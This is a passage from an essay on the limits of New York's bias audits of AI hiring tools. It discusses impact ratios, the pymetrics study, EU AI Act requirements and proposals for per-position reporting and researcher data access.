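A hiring tool that recommended people by lottery would probably do very well in New York's audit. With enough applicants, every group's impact ratio would be close to 1.0, even though the tool measured nothing relevant to the job. Critics raise a similar objection to the games pymetrics used. Bommasani and colleagues cite doubts about whether such games measure stable traits or predict success at work, but their own study didn't test this.

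One reply is that a discrimination audit isn't supposed to find the best way to hire. A lottery wastes the employer's time but doesn't favour one race, and employers already have a reason to stop using tools that choose bad staff. This reply is reasonable for a lottery, but it fails when a tool's badly chosen objective also harms a group, as the health-cost algorithm's did.

An audit can also examine the tool's objective. Article 10 of the EU AI Act is a starting point because it requires providers to state what they assume their data measure. An auditor could ask a hiring vendor why applicants who resemble current employees should be expected to do the job well, then ask for evidence from people the employer hired. This would cost more than calculating ratios, and the employer might have hired too few people to give a clear answer. It would be most worthwhile for tools that reject many applicants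 before anyone reads their applications.

A more worrying criticism is that a narrow audit can do harm by making a tool look safe. A vendor can advertise that an independent auditor tested its product, and few customers will notice that the audit pooled results across all jobs or left out disabled people. Auditors who depend on vendors for work also have a reason not to widen the scope.

Abolishing the audits would remove some evidence as well as false reassurance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used New York's published reports to show that one tool's applicants differed greatly from the population. Bommasani's team went further because pymetrics had shared individual results instead of totals. They warn that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing such data, so they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The EU already requires the largest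 online platforms to provide such access.

New York could make its audits easier to check without going that far. If published summaries gave the number of applicants and recommendations for each position, outsiders could recalculate the ratios. Auditors would have to combine the smallest positions to protect applicants' privacy, but a vendor could no longer hide a large position's low ratio in an average across hundreds of jobs.
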